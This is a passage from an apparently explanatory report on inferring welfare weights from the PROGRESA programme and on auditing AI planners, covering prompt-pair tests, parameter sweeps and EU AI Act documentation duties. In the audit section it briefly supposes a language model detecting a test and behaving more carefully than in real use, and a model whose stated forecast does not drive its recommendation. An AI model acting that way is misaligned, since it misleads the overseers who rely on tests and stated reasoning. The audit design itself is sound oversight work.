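| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Officials gave indigenous households 1.83 times the priority of similar non-indigenous households. But indigenous households gained so much more from the programme that weighting everyone equally would have given them about 7.3 times the priority. Their implied welfare weight was therefore about 16 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 20 percent lower.

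The exact weight is less certain than this interval suggests. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or used each household's eligibility instead of its full rank, the implied weight of indigenous households rose above 1. In both cases, it was still smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. The evidence therefore supports the claim that larger gains explain much of the priority given to indigenous households, but it does not support the claim that the programme discriminated against them.

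PROGRESA's documents emphasized children's health and education, but effects on these account for less than 1 percent of the programme's implied value. Consumption accounts for about 45 percent and the payment itself for the rest. One reason is that the average effect on school attendance was close to zero, and the estimates for health and education are imprecise. The value that surveyed residents put on children's health was much higher than the value implied by the programme.

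Björkegren and colleagues describe the programme's welfare weights as similar to residents' preferences. Both give priority to poorer and less educated households, but residents' weights are much closer to 1. Residents would reduce a household's weight by 6 percent if its head had finished middle school, while the 1999 ranking implies a 52 percent reduction. Residents' answers about income and household size are also too uncertain to rule out equal weights.

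The method can also start with values and work out the policy they imply. A version of PROGRESA designed only to raise school attendance would have put richer households first, because their children's attendance improved more. Monthly absences would have fallen from 0.169 to 0.146 days per child. A ministry could use such calculations to see what policy its stated priorities imply before it commits to them.

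### Why inferred values can be wrong

An auditor who knows more than the officials did can mistake their ignorance for a preference. PROGRESA's designers built the score to identify households with low incomes before the experiment had measured who gained most. They could not have known how much more indigenous households would benefit, so the low implied weight on those households may reflect ignorance rather than a preference.

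An auditor can misread an AI planner in the same way. Suppose a planner with an ε of 1 wrongly predicts that under policy C the richest household would work less and end up with $60,000 instead of $91,000. The planner would then choose A, and an auditor using the correct forecast would conclude that its ε was below 0.76. Retraining the planner to give more weight to inequality would be the wrong remedy, because the error is in its forecast.

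An AI planner is easier to audit than a legislature because the auditor can record its forecast for every policy it considered. The auditor can then infer the planner's values from those forecasts and separately check the forecasts against real data. However, a language model's stated forecast may not drive its recommendation, so the auditor should also supply forecasts and see whether the recommendation changes.

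Missing outcomes cause a different error. The PROGRESA analysis treats any effect it does not measure, such as the families' long-term investment, as nonexistent or worthless. In the five-household example, a system might reject policy A because the new industry behind it would pollute a river. An auditor who saw only the incomes would attribute the rejection to a strong aversion to inequality.

To infer values, the auditor also needs characteristics that affect how much a household gains but that officials do not value in themselves. Without them, welfare weights alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues used family composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials had wanted to favour families with young women, the method would have attributed some of that preference to the outcomes. When officials might value every characteristic, the auditor can assume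 some of the values, such as equal welfare weights, and infer only the rest.

### An audit for an AI planner or adviser

Six steps together would cover many of these problems, though no single test covers them all. In the examples, a finance ministry is considering a planner that recommended policy A.

The ministry should first publish the table of welfare weights and the full objective, including the individual welfare index, the population, the period and any limits on the planner. Outsiders can then run the formula tests, which detect zero weights, unintended penalties and misleading names. A label such as "equality times productivity" is not enough, because rescaling the formula can reverse its result for policy A. Publication does not reveal what a trained system has learned. If an adviser has no formula, the ministry can publish only the prompt, which may contain vague words such as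 "fair."

Results by income group show which groups lose when the overall score rises. For policy A, they would show the losses of the three poorest households. PROGRESA's varied effects are further evidence that an average can hide large differences. But people with the same income can fare differently. If one factory closes and another opens, the losses and gains may cancel out within a group, so the ministry should also report how many people lose and by how much.

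The planner should then repeat its search with different values of ε and different indices. A sweep of this kind detects recommendations that depend on a disputed value. Suppose the fourth household has four members and the others have one each. The table shows the best policy with household income as the index, and with income adjusted for household size and counted once per person:

| Index | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
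|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | A | A | C | C | C |
| Size-adjusted income per person | A | A | A | C | C |

The value of ε at which the best policy switches from A to C rises from about 0.76 to about 0.96, because the large household does slightly better under A. For any ε between these values, the best policy depends on the choice of index. The sweep needs a new policy search for each objective, since a list of policies found with one objective may omit the best policies for another. Even then, the sweep covers only the functions and indices that someone thought to include, though dominance tests can extend the comparison to functions outside Atkinson's family.

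To test a language model, the auditor can write pairs of prompts that differ only in who gains. One version might give $1,000 to renters at the expense of homeowners, and the other the reverse. Pairs that differ only in the groups' income, region or ethnicity can reveal other preferences. Chupilkin's experiment, which varied one forecast at a time, shows that this kind of design can detect large effects. Because a model's answers vary, the auditor needs to run each prompt many times. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in how often a model recommends a policy takes about 390 runs of each version, by the usual statistical standards.

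Some pairs should state the distributional effects and others should only describe the policy, to check whether the model identifies the effects unprompted. Even a well-designed set of pairs may miss preferences that appear only in long conversations. A model might also detect the test and answer more carefully than it would for a minister.

The auditor should also check the recommendation against indicators that the planner never received during training. In the traffic simulation, for example, commuting times would have exposed the blocked on-ramps. The auditor should decide in advance how large a deterioration would block a policy, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. This check is poor at detecting harms that take years to appear.

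Finally, a named body that voters can hold responsible, such as a parliamentary committee or the finance minister, should approve the values and every later change to them. For example, when the government changed PROGRESA's score in 2003 to raise the priority of older people and smaller households, it also more than halved the extra weight on low incomes, according to estimates by Björkegren and colleagues. A committee that saw both sets of weights could have asked whether anyone intended this. Approval does not guarantee good values, and a committee may approve an exponent it does not understand, so it should see the weights for each income group and the point at which the recommended policy changes.

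An audit should take more effort when more is at stake. The formula tests take an afternoon, while an experiment like PROGRESA's takes years. For a minor spending decision, it may be enough to publish the objective and the results by income group.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires part of the first step. Under the European Commission's *Annex 4*, providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare technical documentation that states what the system optimizes for and how much its different parameters matter. The documentation must also give the reasons and assumptions behind key design choices, including assumptions about the people or groups the provider expects the system to be used on.

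This is a useful start, but a provider could meet the requirement by writing that its system maximizes social welfare and listing the parameters. The wording does not require welfare weights by income group. The only trade-offs it mentions are those in the technical solutions a provider adopts to comply with the Act. The documentation is also meant for regulators, so citizens may never see it.

A system that decides who qualifies for public benefits counts as high-risk. A planner that proposes national tax brackets probably does not, because it makes no decision about any individual, even though its choices could affect far more people.

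The duties for the main group of high-risk systems also won't apply until 2 December 2027, because a 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026, but that disclosure doesn't include the system's objective. Raposo (2026), who considers the rules for high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only delayed them and left their substance largely unchanged.

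Guidance on economic analysis covers other parts of the audit. The Green Book requires analysts to show weighted and unweighted results, which amounts to a sweep with two values of ε. The American circular's separate account of distributional effects resembles the results by income group. A ministry could apply both rules to an AI planner now by refusing to consider any recommendation without these results.
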